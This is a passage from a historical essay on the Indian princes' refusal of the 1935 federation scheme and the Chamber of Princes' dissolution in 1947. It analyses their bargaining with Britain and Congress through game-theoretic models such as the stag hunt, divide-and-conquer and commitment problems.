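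Sarila is probably right that the small states could not have resisted much pressure. He points out that most of them gave way to the new Indian government a few years later, though by then Britain was leaving and refusal was far more dangerous. But the small states could more easily have met the federation's threshold for seats than its threshold for population, so Britain would have had to press some of the largest states too, after promising Parliament that it would not press any.

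### Did the rulers want a federation at all?

If the rulers opposed federation in principle, the date of the offer hardly matters. Akins comes close to saying they did. He argues that the princes were committed to "layered sovereignty", in which ruler and Crown each held part of the power to govern, and that they resisted changes to it even when the British proposed them.

This describes the Maharaja of Rewa well, and the Nizam fairly well, but not Bikaner or Bhopal. Those two helped propose federation in 1930 and wanted a tribunal that could bind the Crown, which would have changed the existing order considerably. The rulers who were ready to join in 1939 also fit Akins's argument poorly, although some had attached conditions about their treaty rights.

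Sarila's father gave him a simpler explanation. The rulers who went to the London conferences came home convinced that Congress could not shake British rule, so they saw no need to disturb the existing order. This may have been true of some rulers, but Sarila published this recollection more than sixty years later, and it conflicts with Hoare's 1931 complaint that the princes talked as if Britain would soon leave.

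Ramusack and Copland put more weight on the princes' own choices and rivalries. Ramusack notes that neither the British nor the nationalists treated the princes as insignificant. Her view would be hard to defend if the princes had usually done what British officials wanted. Sir John Davidson's letters of 1932 may have influenced one resolution, but Linlithgow spent three years trying to bring the princes into the federation and failed.

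Sarila objected that Copland made the princes too important. Except for a brief period in the 1930s, Sarila thought, they were a "side-show" to the nationalists' struggle for independence and the Muslim League's campaign for partition. The federal scheme fell entirely within that period. Although the princes had little control over when Britain left India, the Act let them decide whether the federation would begin.

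The feud between Bikaner and Patiala helped to waste the months after the first London conference, when Britain was keenest to please the princes. But rivalries among the princes do not explain the refusal of June 1939, because the conference at Bombay was unanimous.

Recent legal history makes the rulers' bargaining look less like obstruction. In *Sovereignty, International Law, and the Princely States of Colonial South Asia*, Saksena connects the federation debates with the earlier case to the Indian States Committee, which the princes based on the idea that sovereignty is divisible. On that view, a limitation in an Instrument of Accession recorded which powers a state was keeping.

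The princes' advisers Kailas Haksar and K. M. Panikkar also saw a precedent in the German Empire of 1871, which they admired and whose member states had joined on different terms. In 1933 the Chamber hired two German lawyers, Viktor Bruns and Carl Bilfinger, to write an opinion on the states' rights. They pointed to Bavaria, which had kept the right to tax beer although beer taxation was otherwise a federal subject. An Indian ruler who wanted to keep his match revenue was asking for something similar. But a precedent could not make the states put unity first, and the Nizam's advisers admitted in 1937 that the desire for unity was not dominant among the states.

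### What Britain wanted and what it misread

The historian Brandon Marsh, quoted in Legal History Blog's *Marsh reviews Muldoon* (2011), says earlier studies by R. J. Moore and Carl Bridge showed that the Act was meant to "hold India to the Empire", in Linlithgow's words. Elected provincial ministries would encourage moderate politicians, while the princes and British safeguards would restrain Congress at the centre.

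These aims help explain why nationalists disliked the scheme, but they explain less well why the rulers refused it, since several of the safeguards existed to protect the rulers. There is also little sign that Britain was content for the federation to fail. Linlithgow repeatedly asked for permission to offer more money and apply more pressure.

Andrew Muldoon, whose 2009 book Marsh was reviewing, argues that officials believed the Act would cripple Congress because they had an outdated picture of India. They thought peasants had no interest in politics and that Congress was still a party of "semi-educated" urban clerks, and poor intelligence kept them from learning otherwise. So the provincial elections of 1937 surprised them.

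Muldoon's explanation works best where officials lacked good information. It works less well for the India Office's faith that the princes would "swim into the net". That faith looks like the same kind of mistake, but Willingdon and Linlithgow had both given London sound warnings about the princes. London held back largely because it feared another fight among Conservatives.

### Would it have lasted?

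The rulers' signatures alone could not have made the federation work. Moore (1974), in *The Crisis of Indian Unity, 1917-40*, treats the scheme as part of a wider British and Indian failure to find a form of government that would keep India united after independence. The princes were one of several parties, and most of the others were dissatisfied too.

Opposition from Congress might not have prevented federation. Congress had condemned the 1935 Act and still took office under its provincial part in 1937, and it might have done the same at the centre. But the central government would have offered it much worse terms. If every state had joined, a majority in the Federal Assembly would have required 188 of the 375 seats, so without support from the members appointed by the rulers, Congress would have needed three-quarters of British India's 250 seats. This would have given it strong reason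 to keep demanding elections in the states, so accession would probably not have ended the protests that frightened the rulers.

Divided authority would also have caused trouble. In March, The Spectator (1939) observed that the smooth working of the constitution might depend on paramountcy, which the Governor-General would still exercise under federation in a separate role. If he had used it to protect a ruler from popular protest, he could have lost his federal ministers.

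The war would soon have tested the federation. Provincial Congress ministries resigned in the autumn of 1939 because Linlithgow had taken India into the war without consulting Indian leaders. If the federation had begun in April 1938, as he hoped, any Congress ministers at the centre would have faced the same decision after eighteen months. Linlithgow could have taken over the federal government under his emergency powers, and the rulers would have remained members, since the Act gave them no way to leave. But a federation run by the Governor-General alone would have differed little from the system it replaced.

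Many of the states were also too weak to last as separate governments. Sarila wrote that, excluding the smallest units in western India, only 18 of nearly 350 states were considered viable. Ashton shows that in the spring of 1939 Linlithgow and Zetland decided that states with revenues below Rs 10 lakhs (about £75,000) must share police, courts, schools and health services with their neighbours. They also concluded that the petty estates with no representation in the Chamber would have to merge into larger states. Copland found no evidence that the states were about to collapse. He may be right about the larger ones, but even the British no longer expected all the states of 1935 to remain separate.

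Recent work on the London conferences raises doubts about how much Indian support the scheme ever had. *Round Table Conference Geographies* counts 128 delegates over the three sessions, all selected by Britain. Gandhi was the only Congress representative, and he attended only the second session. Legg argues that the organisers let delegates speak freely and at length but used procedure and committees to limit the conclusions they could reach. The enthusiasm for federation in November 1930 is therefore poor evidence of what Indian politicians as a whole would have accepted.

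The idea of federation had wider support than the 1935 scheme. Sarath Pillai argues in *Federalism Against Democracy* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that princes, Liberals and Muslims, through their advocacy, did much to build a political consensus for federation after the London conferences. The princes and many Muslims feared what a simple parliamentary majority might do. Pillai notes that Nehru grudgingly accepted as late as December 1946 that provinces and states would keep all powers not assigned to the centre. A loose federation was therefore still conceivable more than seven years after the princes' refusal.

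The proposed federation was hard to defend because hereditary rulers would appoint a third of its lower house. B. R. Ambedkar, a leader of the Dalits (the castes that other Hindus treated as untouchable) who later led the drafting of India's constitution, attacked the scheme in *Federation versus Freedom* in 1939. He thought the princes would use their place in the federation to hold back India's political freedom. The rulers might have kept their states' seats by letting their subjects elect the members, but few were willing to share power at home.

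Even a short-lived federation might have changed what followed. Purushotham (2019) argues in *Federating the Raj* that the princely states were decisive in the failure of federation and the turn to partition. In March 1940, six months after Linlithgow's announcement, the Muslim League called for independent states in the north-west and east of India. The sequence fits this argument, but Muslim writers had already published several rival constitutional plans in 1939, and the League had its own reasons to fear a central government with a Hindu majority. It would still have had those reasons if the princes had signed, though the members they appointed to the federal legislature would have made it harder for Congress to govern alone.

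## How did the Chamber of Princes end?

The Chamber of Princes ended with British rule on 15 August 1947, but its members had stopped acting together that April. They had shown unity in December 1944, when the Chancellor and the Standing Committee resigned over the states' future relations with the Crown. But in the spring of 1947, several of the same rulers ignored the Chancellor's advice and sent representatives to the assembly that was writing India's constitution.

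Much of the detail comes from Menon, who advised the last three Viceroys on constitutional reform and then ran the department that brought the states into India. He had access to the documents, but he had opposed some of the Chamber's demands.

### What the princes wanted during the war

The princes supported the war and hoped for a promise in return. In January 1940 the Standing Committee asked Lord Linlithgow, the Viceroy, to make no commitment affecting the states without the rulers' consent. In March the Chamber offered Britain every possible help and demanded that any future constitution preserve the states' autonomy and rights.

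Two years later, with Japanese troops advancing through Burma, the British government sent Sir Stafford Cripps, a cabinet minister, to offer India a new constitution after the war. Each province and state would be free to stay out. The princes were divided before he arrived. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Indian Prince's Action* (1942), the Nawab of Bhopal had resigned from the Chamber by 18 March 1942, reportedly because he disagreed with other rulers about how to present their case.

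When the princes' representatives met Cripps on 2 April, they asked whether states that stayed out could form a sovereign union of their own. He saw no fundamental difficulty but could not commit the cabinet. He told them that Britain would keep protecting such states, by force as a last resort. On 10 April the princes formally asked for the right to form a union. The request went well beyond the confederation scheme of 1931, under which the states would have entered an Indian federation as a group.

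Congress and the Muslim League rejected Cripps's offer, but the princes still wanted answers. The ruler of Nawanagar, then Chancellor, wrote to the Political Department on 1 June 1942 and received a reply in January 1943.

| What the Chancellor wanted | What the Political Department replied |
|---|---|
| A statement that Britain stood firmly by its treaties | Britain would meet its "fundamental obligations", but usage had altered the literal meaning of the treaties, and rulers would have to adapt and pool some of their powers |
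| An assurance that Britain would not press rulers to set up machinery for their subjects' grievances | Britain supported the idea, but each ruler could choose the form |
| A right for states to form their own union | The idea raised considerable practical difficulties |

Linlithgow was blunter in private. On the advice of Menon and his predecessor, he told the Secretary of State that a separate union of states was "not practical politics".

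Under the Attachment Scheme of 1943, Britain also attached minor states and estates in Kathiawar and Gujarat, with about 800,000 people between them, to larger neighbours. Some members of the Chamber gained from this, but it reminded them that Britain could still rearrange the states when it chose.

### The resignations of December 1944

By September 1944 Bhopal was back in the Chamber as its Chancellor. Menon writes that he wanted to make the rulers a "Third Force" in Indian politics. If the central government was weak, and Congress and the League opposed each other within it, the states could hold the balance.

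That month Bhopal gave notice of a resolution for the Chamber's December session. It declared that Britain could not transfer the Crown's relationship with the states to anyone else without the states' consent, and complained that Britain had been altering that relationship unilaterally. Lord Wavell, who had succeeded Linlithgow in 1943, disallowed the resolution on 26 November because he did not want a public debate on delicate matters he was already discussing with the rulers.

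Wavell formally replied to the princes on 2 December. The next day, according to Hansard's *Indian States (Chamber of Princes)* (1944), Bhopal told him that the Chancellor, the Pro-Chancellor and 19 members of the Standing Committee had resigned. The session could not go ahead. On 4 December eighty rulers met informally at Delhi and endorsed the resignations. The Maharaja of Gwalior chaired the meeting.

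The princes did not publish their reasons. The Gisborne Herald's *Princes' Rights* (1944) reported that they had demanded a guarantee that their relations with the Crown would not change when Britain handed power to an Indian government, and that Wavell had refused. *Time* magazine's *Princes on Strike* (1944) instead blamed Wavell's plans to modernise the small states. Both are plausible, since the disallowed resolution covered both complaints. Leo Amery, the Secretary of State, told the Commons that Wavell's reply contained nothing new in principle. This may well have been true, but the princes were objecting to the existing policy.

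*Time* named nine of those who resigned, including Bhopal, Bikaner, Patiala and Jaipur, who would be on opposite sides in 1947. (It described the nine as the whole Standing Committee, but Amery's figures are more likely to be right.)

The princes gave up some of their leverage at once by assuring Wavell that they would still do their utmost for the war. The Chamber was still not working normally on 1 March 1945, according to Hansard (1945), and an MP complained that Britain was letting the breach widen. On 25 June Wavell promised that Britain would not transfer the states' relationship with the Crown without their consent. In return, the princes promised not to withhold consent unreasonably, and the Standing Committee withdrew its resignation.

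This was a modest gain, because the Indian States Committee had supported the same principle in 1929 without that condition. Wavell repeated the promise when the Chamber met in January 1946. Dawn reported him as saying that Britain did not intend "to initiate any change in this relationship or these rights without your consent". Neither assurance covered what would happen to the states if Britain left India.

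### Paramountcy without an heir

In March 1946 Britain's new Labour government sent three ministers, known as the Cabinet Mission, to settle how Indians would write their constitution. Clement Attlee, the Prime Minister, hoped the princely states would take part, but said that there could be "no positive veto on advance". Under the 1935 Act the rulers had been able to prevent a federation by staying out, but now British India could go ahead without them.

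On 2 April Bhopal told the Mission that the states wanted as much sovereignty as possible, and suggested they might form a third India if the country was divided. That afternoon Lord Pethick-Lawrence, the Secretary of State, told the Standing Committee that paramountcy would end when British India became independent. Britain would keep no troops there to maintain order, so it could not meet its obligations to the rulers. In 1939 officials had hidden their doubts about protecting the princes. Pethick-Lawrence was open with the princes, but he did not plan to tell the politicians of British India unless he had to, because that might weaken the states' position in negotiations.

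The Mission gave Bhopal a memorandum on 12 May and published it ten days later. Under it, Britain would neither keep paramountcy nor transfer it to a new government, and the rights the states had surrendered to the Crown would return to them. The states would then have to make a federal or other political arrangement with whoever governed British India. The Mission's plan of 16 May proposed a union that would control only foreign affairs, defence and communications. The states would have up to 93 seats in a Constituent Assembly.

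*The debates over India's constitutional future* (2026), a study of British policy, concludes that the Mission essentially sidestepped the question of the states. This is fair regarding the terms of union, which the Mission left to negotiation. But its decision on paramountcy removed both the power the princes resented and the protection they relied on.

The states' representatives had told the Mission that paramountcy should lapse rather than pass to an Indian government, but Bhopal still felt abandoned. On 2 June he protested to Wavell that Britain could not mean to leave the states as "a sort of no man's child".

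Sir Conrad Corfield, who headed the Political Department, told the princes a few days later that the lapse of paramountcy put them in the best possible bargaining position. He had a good legal case, because the new India would not inherit Britain's powers over them. But Menon points out that only a few states could have handled serious internal trouble on their own. The Standing Committee accepted the Mission's plan as a fair basis for negotiation and appointed a Negotiating Committee.

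### Bhopal against Bikaner

The Constituent Assembly first met on 9 December 1946, without members from the states, and the Muslim League boycotted it. On 29 January 1947, rulers meeting at Bombay set out their conditions for taking part. Each state would decide for itself whether to join the union, which would have only the powers that the states gave it and could not interfere with their constitutions, borders or dynasties. The rulers also declared that only their Negotiating Committee could conduct the preliminary talks.

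These conditions did not fit together well, because if the final decision belonged to each state, the Chamber could not stop a ruler from making his own arrangements. The Assembly had allowed for this. *Committee Reports* (1947) records that it had authorised its negotiators to confer with the Chamber's committee "and with other representatives of Indian States". The Maharaja of Cochin had already announced in July 1946 that he would send elected representatives. On 8 February 1947, the day the two committees first met, Baroda's chief minister, Sir B. L. Mitter, announced that his state was negotiating separately.

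At that meeting Bhopal asked for assurances on the rulers' conditions before discussing anything else. Jawaharlal Nehru and Vallabhbhai Patel, representing Congress, wanted to discuss only how the states would enter the Assembly. The Maharaja of Patiala helped break the deadlock the next day by asking for clarification. Nehru then said Congress would not obstruct monarchy in the states, change their borders without consent or force them to join.

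On 20 February Attlee announced that Britain would leave by June 1948. The committees met again on 1 March and agreed by the next day that at least half of the states' representatives should be elected. The princes had made a considerable concession, since the 1935 Act had let rulers choose all of their states' members. But Bhopal would not let the states join the Assembly's committees until he had consulted a general conference of rulers.

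Sadul Singh of Bikaner and Yadavindra Singh of Patiala now both opposed the Nawab of Bhopal. Their late fathers, Ganga Singh and Bhupinder Singh, had been rivals in 1931, and Bhopal had been Ganga Singh's ally.

Before the conference, Bikaner circulated a statement against Bhopal's policy of "wait-and-see". He argued that India would need a strong central government when the British left and that the states would suffer without one. He warned that staying out would look like helping the Muslim League, and that the rulers' subjects wanted to join and were watching what their princes did. He added that a state that waited to negotiate with the finished government would have no more influence over it than it had over the existing one. According to Ommcom News, princes who agreed with Bikaner also asked why they should be more loyal to the Mission's plan than Britain, which had changed its own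 timetable.

Bhopal wanted the states to stay together until the Assembly had ratified what the two committees had agreed. He had reason to want firm commitments, because the states would soon have no outside power to appeal to. But his strategy could work only if Congress needed the states' agreement to proceed, and the Assembly was already sitting.

Bikaner walked out of the Standing Committee on 1 April. The next day the conference adopted a compromise that let individual states enter the Assembly at "the appropriate stage", after ratification. Nehru replied that his committee only had to report to the Assembly, not seek ratification. Bhopal advised the states to stay out and appealed to Patiala, the Pro-Chancellor, to follow the conference's decision. Patiala answered that the office placed no special obligation on his government.

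On 18 April Nehru warned that the country would treat any state that stayed out of the Assembly as hostile. Liaquat Ali Khan, a leader of the Muslim League, urged the states to ignore this "idle threat". But Baroda, Cochin, Bikaner and Patiala had decided before Nehru spoke, so his warning could not have caused the split.

Menon lists seven states whose representatives took their seats on 28 April: Baroda, Bikaner, Cochin, Jaipur, Jodhpur, Patiala and Rewa. The official record of the Constituent Assembly of India (1947) adds Udaipur. Basu's *Princes Finally Join the Constituent Assembly, Even as Partition Looms* (2025) gives sixteen states, but that may be the number of delegates, since several states sent more than one. K. M. Panikkar, who had helped write the Chamber's federal plan in 1930, attended as Bikaner's minister. Mitter told the Assembly that the states' delegates were present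 "by right of being Indians, not by sufferance".

The Assembly adopted its negotiators' report the same day, which left little of Bhopal's procedural objection. Other states gradually followed.

Narendra Singh of Sarila, writing in Times Higher Education, says that most rulers disowned Bhopal because he sided openly with Muhammad Ali Jinnah, and that this paralysed the Chamber. That was probably true by July, but even Menon admits that in early April most rulers preferred Bhopal's policy to Bikaner's. The princes did not divide simply by religion. The Hindu ruler of Indore joined Bhopal in opposing accession that summer, and Travancore, also under a Hindu ruler, announced in June that it would become independent.

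### The Chamber closes

On 3 June Lord Mountbatten, who had replaced Wavell in March, announced that Britain would hand over power to two countries, India and Pakistan. Partition ended Bhopal's hope of holding the balance between Congress and the League in one central government. He resigned as Chancellor, describing the Chamber as *functus officio*, meaning it had no further function. He withdrew his state from the Chamber and all its committees, and said he would negotiate for Bhopal alone.

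Patiala took over as Chancellor. The Standing Committee resolved that the Chamber would cease to exist when paramountcy lapsed, a date Britain had now brought forward to 15 August 1947. The larger states planned a replacement organisation and drafted a constitution, but the smaller states distrusted them, and the rulers could not settle their personal differences in time.

Mountbatten addressed the Chamber only once, at a special session on 25 July. He urged the rulers to accede before 15 August and named ten of them and twelve ministers to go through the documents. They finished in six days, whereas the princes and Britain had spent more than three years on the same task in the 1930s.

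### The terms of 1947 and 1939

By 15 August 1947 nearly all the states had acceded, the great majority of them to India. Hyderabad and Kashmir had joined neither country, and Junagadh announced that day that it was joining Pakistan.

| | Terms refused in 1939 | India's terms in 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | A long federal list, including customs and some taxes, with agreed limitations | Defence, external affairs and communications |
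| Money | Some existing revenue protected, after years of bargaining | No financial commitment |
| Changes for individual rulers | Negotiable within limits | None to the standard text |
| Treaty rights outside federal subjects | Protection by the Governor-General, which a ruler could not enforce | No British protection; existing practical arrangements continued until the parties agreed on new ones |
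| If a ruler refused | Britain remained the paramount power | Paramountcy ended, and India would not agree to continue existing arrangements |

The rulers got better terms in 1947 than under the 1935 federation scheme, both on the legislative subjects they had to cede and on money. Travancore, which drew nearly half its revenue from customs and related duties, could accede without giving up any of that revenue. Menon had proposed a similar scheme to Linlithgow in December 1942, limited to defence and external affairs, but Linlithgow did not act on it.

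The rulers did much worse on protection. Menon told Patel that treaty rights had wrecked the earlier negotiations, and that the end of paramountcy would let India start with "a clean slate". He also understood defence to include internal security, so a ruler who acceded gave the Indian government the right to enter his state if order broke down. The full Instrument was only for the 140 states whose rulers had full powers. Over 70 intermediate rulers signed a version that kept their powers at the existing level, while more than 300 petty estates handed their remaining powers to the central government.

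Sarila, who served on Mountbatten's staff, agreed with Ian Copland that Mountbatten had bullied the princes into signing, but thought there was no other way to save them from something worse. Patel and Mountbatten had both promised not to interfere in the states' internal affairs. Scroll.in reports that the Indian government broke those promises within months by merging small states into Orissa and the Central Provinces.

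## Why could the princes block an agreement but not win their terms?

The princes could stop the federation by doing nothing. It could not begin without enough of their signatures, and Britain had promised Parliament not to press them. But doing nothing could not get them a limit on paramountcy or an enforceable guarantee of their treaty rights, because Britain would have had to grant these and later governments would have had to honour them.

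Refusing to join could win the rulers their terms only if Britain stood to lose a good deal without them. Linlithgow badly wanted the federation, but when he suspended it in September 1939 the Government of India carried on as before. During the talks, the rulers won concessions over customs, matches and sugar, but nothing that bound the Crown.

There are at least five possible reasons. Each prince may have left the bargaining to the others, or Britain may have divided them by dealing with each separately. Britain may also have been unable to make a promise the princes could rely on. The princes needed Britain's protection while they bargained with it, and few of them could count on their own subjects. Economists and political scientists have worked out the theory behind the first three reasons in some detail. The last two rest more on the history.

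### Who would do the work?

Olson's central claim in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), as quoted by Ostrom, is that self-interested people will not act on a common interest unless their group is "quite small" or there is coercion "or some other special device". A member who does nothing enjoys the result as much as one who worked for it, so each would rather leave the work to others. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson also described an "exploitation of the great by the small". A member with a very large stake may find it worthwhile to act alone, and the small members then benefit without contributing.

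Some of the Chamber's history fits the idea that princes left collective work to others because they could benefit without contributing. The Standing Committee went seven years without a permanent office, though every ruler who wanted limits on paramountcy would have gained from one. The press law of 1922 protected even princes who had never attended a session. The Chamber also could not make members contribute or keep to a common decision.

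Medium-sized states did most of the Chamber's work, while Hyderabad stayed away. The Nizam of Hyderabad and the ruler of Baroda thought their own treaties were better than most, so they expected to lose from codification, which would have set common rules for all the states. The Nizam was therefore not leaving others to work for something he wanted. Olson's theory of collective action, in which the largest members of a group carry the smaller ones, fits this case poorly because it assumes that the members share an interest, and the princes hardly shared one on codification.

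The number of states was probably not the main difficulty either. The sociologist Pamela Oliver argues against Olson that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. She cites research on student demonstrations, which need a minimum number of willing students, and a big university is more likely to have them. The Chamber likewise found enough active princes, but they had no way to commit the rest.

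### Five states and a federation

A small example shows why this mattered. Suppose five equal states are deciding whether to join a federation that needs three members, and each ruler must choose without knowing what the others will do. If all five refuse, Britain gives each a guarantee worth 10. A ruler who joins gets 2. If three or more join, the federation begins and those who refused get −5. If only one or two join, there is no federation, but those who refused get 0 because the united front has broken.

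| How many of the other four join | What a ruler gets by refusing | What he gets by joining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
| One or two | 0 | 2 |
| Three or four | −5 | 2 |

If everyone refuses, no ruler has a reason to change his mind, since joining would take him from 10 to 2. If everyone joins, no ruler has a reason to pull out, since that would leave four members in the federation and take him from 2 to −5. Both outcomes are therefore stable, though the rulers are much better off if everyone refuses. A mixture of joining and refusing is not stable, because each ruler who refused would have done better by joining.

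Any three of the five rulers can block this federation by refusing. But all five are needed to obtain the guarantee, so a single ruler can prevent the others from getting it.

That makes refusal risky. Suppose a ruler thinks that each of the others is equally likely to hold out, and that they decide independently. He should refuse only if he puts that likelihood at just over 70 per cent or higher. Even at 70 per cent, the chance that all four hold out is only about 24 per cent, whereas joining guarantees him a payoff of 2.

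The result would be different if the guarantee survived one or two defections, so that rulers who refused still got 10 as long as no federation formed. A ruler should then refuse even if he thought each of the others was only about 37 per cent likely to refuse. A group is therefore much easier to break if it needs unanimity to win anything than if it needs only a majority.

### How separate offers can break a group

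Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all co-operate, but can each catch a hare alone. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) considers an outsider who would be harmed if the players co-operated, and who can sabotage their communications, bribe some of them or impose penalties. The paper includes imperialism among its applications.

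In the five-state example, Britain needs to bribe only one ruler. It offers him an extra 9 for joining, which brings his total to 11. That is more than he could get by refusing, so he signs. The other four can no longer obtain the guarantee, so each does best to join for 2. Britain has spent 9 to avoid giving guarantees worth 50, and the five rulers get 19 between them.

Britain might not need a bribe. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies a principal who publicly offers a contract to each of several agents. Each agent compares his offer with what he would get by refusing while everyone else accepts. If the others' acceptance hurts those who refuse, the principal can offer worse terms, and more agents sign than would be best for all the parties together.

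In one of Segal's cases, a monopolist pays customers not to buy from any rival. Each customer who signs makes it less likely that a rival will enter the market, so those who have not signed gain less from their freedom to buy elsewhere. A ruler who expected the other four to join would be in a similar position. He would accept anything better than −5, so Britain could worsen the terms of joining by almost 7 before he stayed out. Segal assumes that the agents settle on the outcome the principal prefers, but another outcome may suit them better, as in the five-state example.

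Lawsuits show a similar effect. Spier and Che (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, find that a defendant facing several plaintiffs, each with fixed legal costs, can make them settle for less than their claims are jointly worth. More plaintiffs make the problem worse. The princes also had a long list of claims against one defendant, but unlike plaintiffs in a lawsuit, they could not go to court if the Crown's offer was too low.

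### Did Britain divide the princes?

In the nineteenth century Britain did much of what these theories describe, keeping the rulers from dealing with one another and settling new questions with one state at a time. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) offers an explanation of why neighbours might not object. In its model, an attacker moves against one victim while a second looks on. The two could resist effectively together, but the second does not know whether the attacker also wants something from her.

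A bystander stays out of the fight if she thinks she is unlikely enough to be attacked herself. Suppose that she and the victim would still have a 20 per cent chance of defeat if they fought together, and that fighting would cause each of them two-fifths of the losses that conquest would. She should then join only if she thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that she is next. She may be less willing to help when attacking brings the attacker heavy losses, because such an attack suggests that the attacker had some special reason to want that one victim.

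Che and colleagues suggest that Indian states had reason to see British intervention elsewhere as a local dispute. The suggestion is brief but plausible for the period of conquest. It might also help explain the reaction to depositions in the 1920s, when Britain intervened so seldom that each case could look like one ruler's misconduct. It does not explain the failure over codification. By then the princes knew that a ruling against one state could set a precedent for all, and this was one of their main complaints.

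Britain could also divide the princes by rank. In *A Theory of Political Favoritism and Internal Conflicts* (2020), Camboni and Porcellacchia argue that a government can weaken joint resistance to taxation by ranking groups and giving the stronger ones higher status and lower taxes. Gun salutes gave the largest states higher status, and their rulers were reluctant to sit with lower-ranked princes. But Britain did not favour these states financially in the same way. Mysore had a 21-gun salute but paid a third of all the tribute.

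By the late 1930s Britain had given up many of the methods that Posner and colleagues list. It had set up a Chamber where the princes could meet. Its promise to Parliament ruled out open penalties. Linlithgow's emissaries saw the rulers separately but could not offer bribes, because London would not let them bargain.

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examines what happens when a principal may not offer different contracts to different agents. Britain was not fully bound by such a rule, since it accepted some differences between the states, but Zetland's fear that every state would demand what one received limited it similarly.

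A larger problem with this explanation is that a successful policy of divide and conquer should have won Britain more than enough signatures, but in 1939 it got too few.

### Why fear of being left out did not work

The India Office expected each ruler to fear being left out, which is the −5 in the example. He would see that the others would join, and that he would have no voice in all-India affairs if he did not. Linlithgow reported in August 1937 that he saw no sign of this fear.

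Rulers had good reasons not to join the federation immediately. A ruler who stayed out would still have the Crown as his paramount power and could join later. He also had strong grounds to doubt that the federation would begin soon.

Some rulers might even have gained if others joined and they did not. The members appointed by the princes would have restrained Congress in the federal legislature, and a ruler who stayed out could have benefited from this without giving up any powers. Segal finds that too few agents sign an agreement when their signatures help those who refuse. In his example, someone who would run a company better tries to take it over, and each shareholder would like the others to sell while he keeps his shares and waits for them to rise. There is no clear evidence that rulers reasoned like this, but it would fit their conduct better than the India Office's theory did.

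The example is also wrong about the reward for refusing. At Bombay in June 1939 the princes came closer to a united refusal than at any other time, but Britain offered them no guarantee. Different numbers, though only illustrative, better reflect how the two sides saw the choice.

| | Original example | Roughly the India Office's view | Perhaps the view of most rulers in 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone refuses | 10 | 0 | 0 |
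| A ruler joins | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A ruler stays outside a working federation | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Stable outcome | All refuse, or all join | All join | All refuse |

Officials could wait if the India Office's figures were right, because joining was then always the better choice for a ruler. But if the rulers' own figures were right, refusing was always better, and they could refuse without trusting one another. This would explain why princes who had quarrelled since 1931 agreed so easily at Bombay. Most of them preferred to stay as they were, and they had not solved the problem of holding together to win better terms.

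If the rulers had seen joining as a small loss but exclusion as a large one, both outcomes would have been stable again. Much depended, then, on how they expected to fare outside the federation, and the India Office does not seem to have tested its assumption about this before relying on it.

Several other simplifications in the example matter. Its five states are equal, unlike the real ones. Its rulers all want the same guarantee, but in 1932 Rewa feared the binding tribunal that Bikaner wanted. They also choose once, while the real rulers bargained for years as Congress grew stronger. A real ruler who signed early risked little if others held back, since he could make his Instrument lapse if the federation had not begun by a certain date.

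### A promise that nobody could enforce

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both would be better off with a settlement. One reason is that a party may be unable to bind itself to keep a bargain. A state that is growing stronger can promise its neighbour moderate treatment, but both sides know it will be able to demand more later. Even if the rising state concedes everything today, the neighbour may lose more later than it gains now, so it may prefer to fight while it still can. A third party able to guarantee the agreement would solve the problem, but sovereign states have no authority above them.

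Powell (2006) develops the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem*, tracing several kinds of breakdown to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. These breakdowns can happen even when neither side misunderstands the other.

Concessions can themselves cause such a shift. In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for defending Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. Fearon adds that such cases lead to war only under restrictive conditions, because two sides that can trade territory in small enough pieces can keep adjusting the bargain as they go.

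The rulers could limit what they handed over, but membership was permanent and the power of the federal ministers was likely to grow. Ashton quotes Sir Reginald Glancy, a former political officer on the Secretary of State's council, who wrote in July 1935 that the princes' final decision would be "largely influenced by the reactions of British India to the new bill". Glancy saw that the princes were judging their future partners in British India as well as Britain.

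The tribunal that leading princes had sought since 1918 would have been the third party in Fearon's argument. The Federal Court would also have filled that role if Britain had let it enforce the princes' treaty rights.

In Fearon's theory, the stronger party could keep its word but will have reason not to. This needs some adjustment here, because by 1939 British officials privately doubted that they would be able to keep theirs. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and reason to mislead the other about it. The officials' silence about their doubts is a good example, though the rulers had largely guessed the truth.

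Fearon's argument about commitment explains less of the 1920s, because it applies when both sides would accept a bargain if someone could enforce it. When the princes asked Britain to define paramountcy, Britain was strong enough to keep to a definition but did not want to give up its discretion.

### Needing protection from the other side

Britain could refuse the princes' terms because the princes had so little to threaten it with. In Powell's basic bargaining model, the weaker side can win better terms only if it expects to get more from fighting than it already has. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, and the weaker holds 30. Fighting would destroy a fifth of the total, and the winner would take the remaining 80. If the weaker side has a 10 per cent chance of winning, it can expect only 8 from a fight, so the stronger side need not offer more than the 30 it already holds. If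 its chance of winning were 50 per cent, it could expect 40, and the stronger side would have to offer at least that much to avoid a fight.

The princes were in the weaker position. They could not make war, they had no allies abroad, and most of them expected Britain to defend them. They could withhold their signatures, but doing so left Britain in charge of India.

The princes could not easily threaten to weaken Britain, because Britain protected them. Rewa and Hyderabad used this argument at Simla to oppose limiting paramountcy. In December 1944 the Chamber's leaders resigned over the Crown's plans, but promised that same week to keep helping with the war.

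The events of 1947 are strong evidence for this explanation. When paramountcy ended, the rulers were legally free of the power they had tried to limit for thirty years. But they were much weaker without it, and most soon signed India's terms.

The rulers refused to join the federation in 1939 because they no longer believed that joining would keep them protected. Their dependence on Britain does not by itself explain the refusal, since Britain wanted them to join.

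### Rulers without their subjects

Fearon and Powell's usual treatment of a state as a single actor fits princely states poorly. Ashton shows that some rulers did not fully control even their own nobility. In Udaipur, 28 principal nobles held just over half the land and had the allegiance of nearly a third of the people. In Hyderabad, 32 estates had their own police forces and judicial powers. The Hindu ruler of Kashmir governed a largely Muslim population, and the Muslim Nizam of Hyderabad governed a largely Hindu one.

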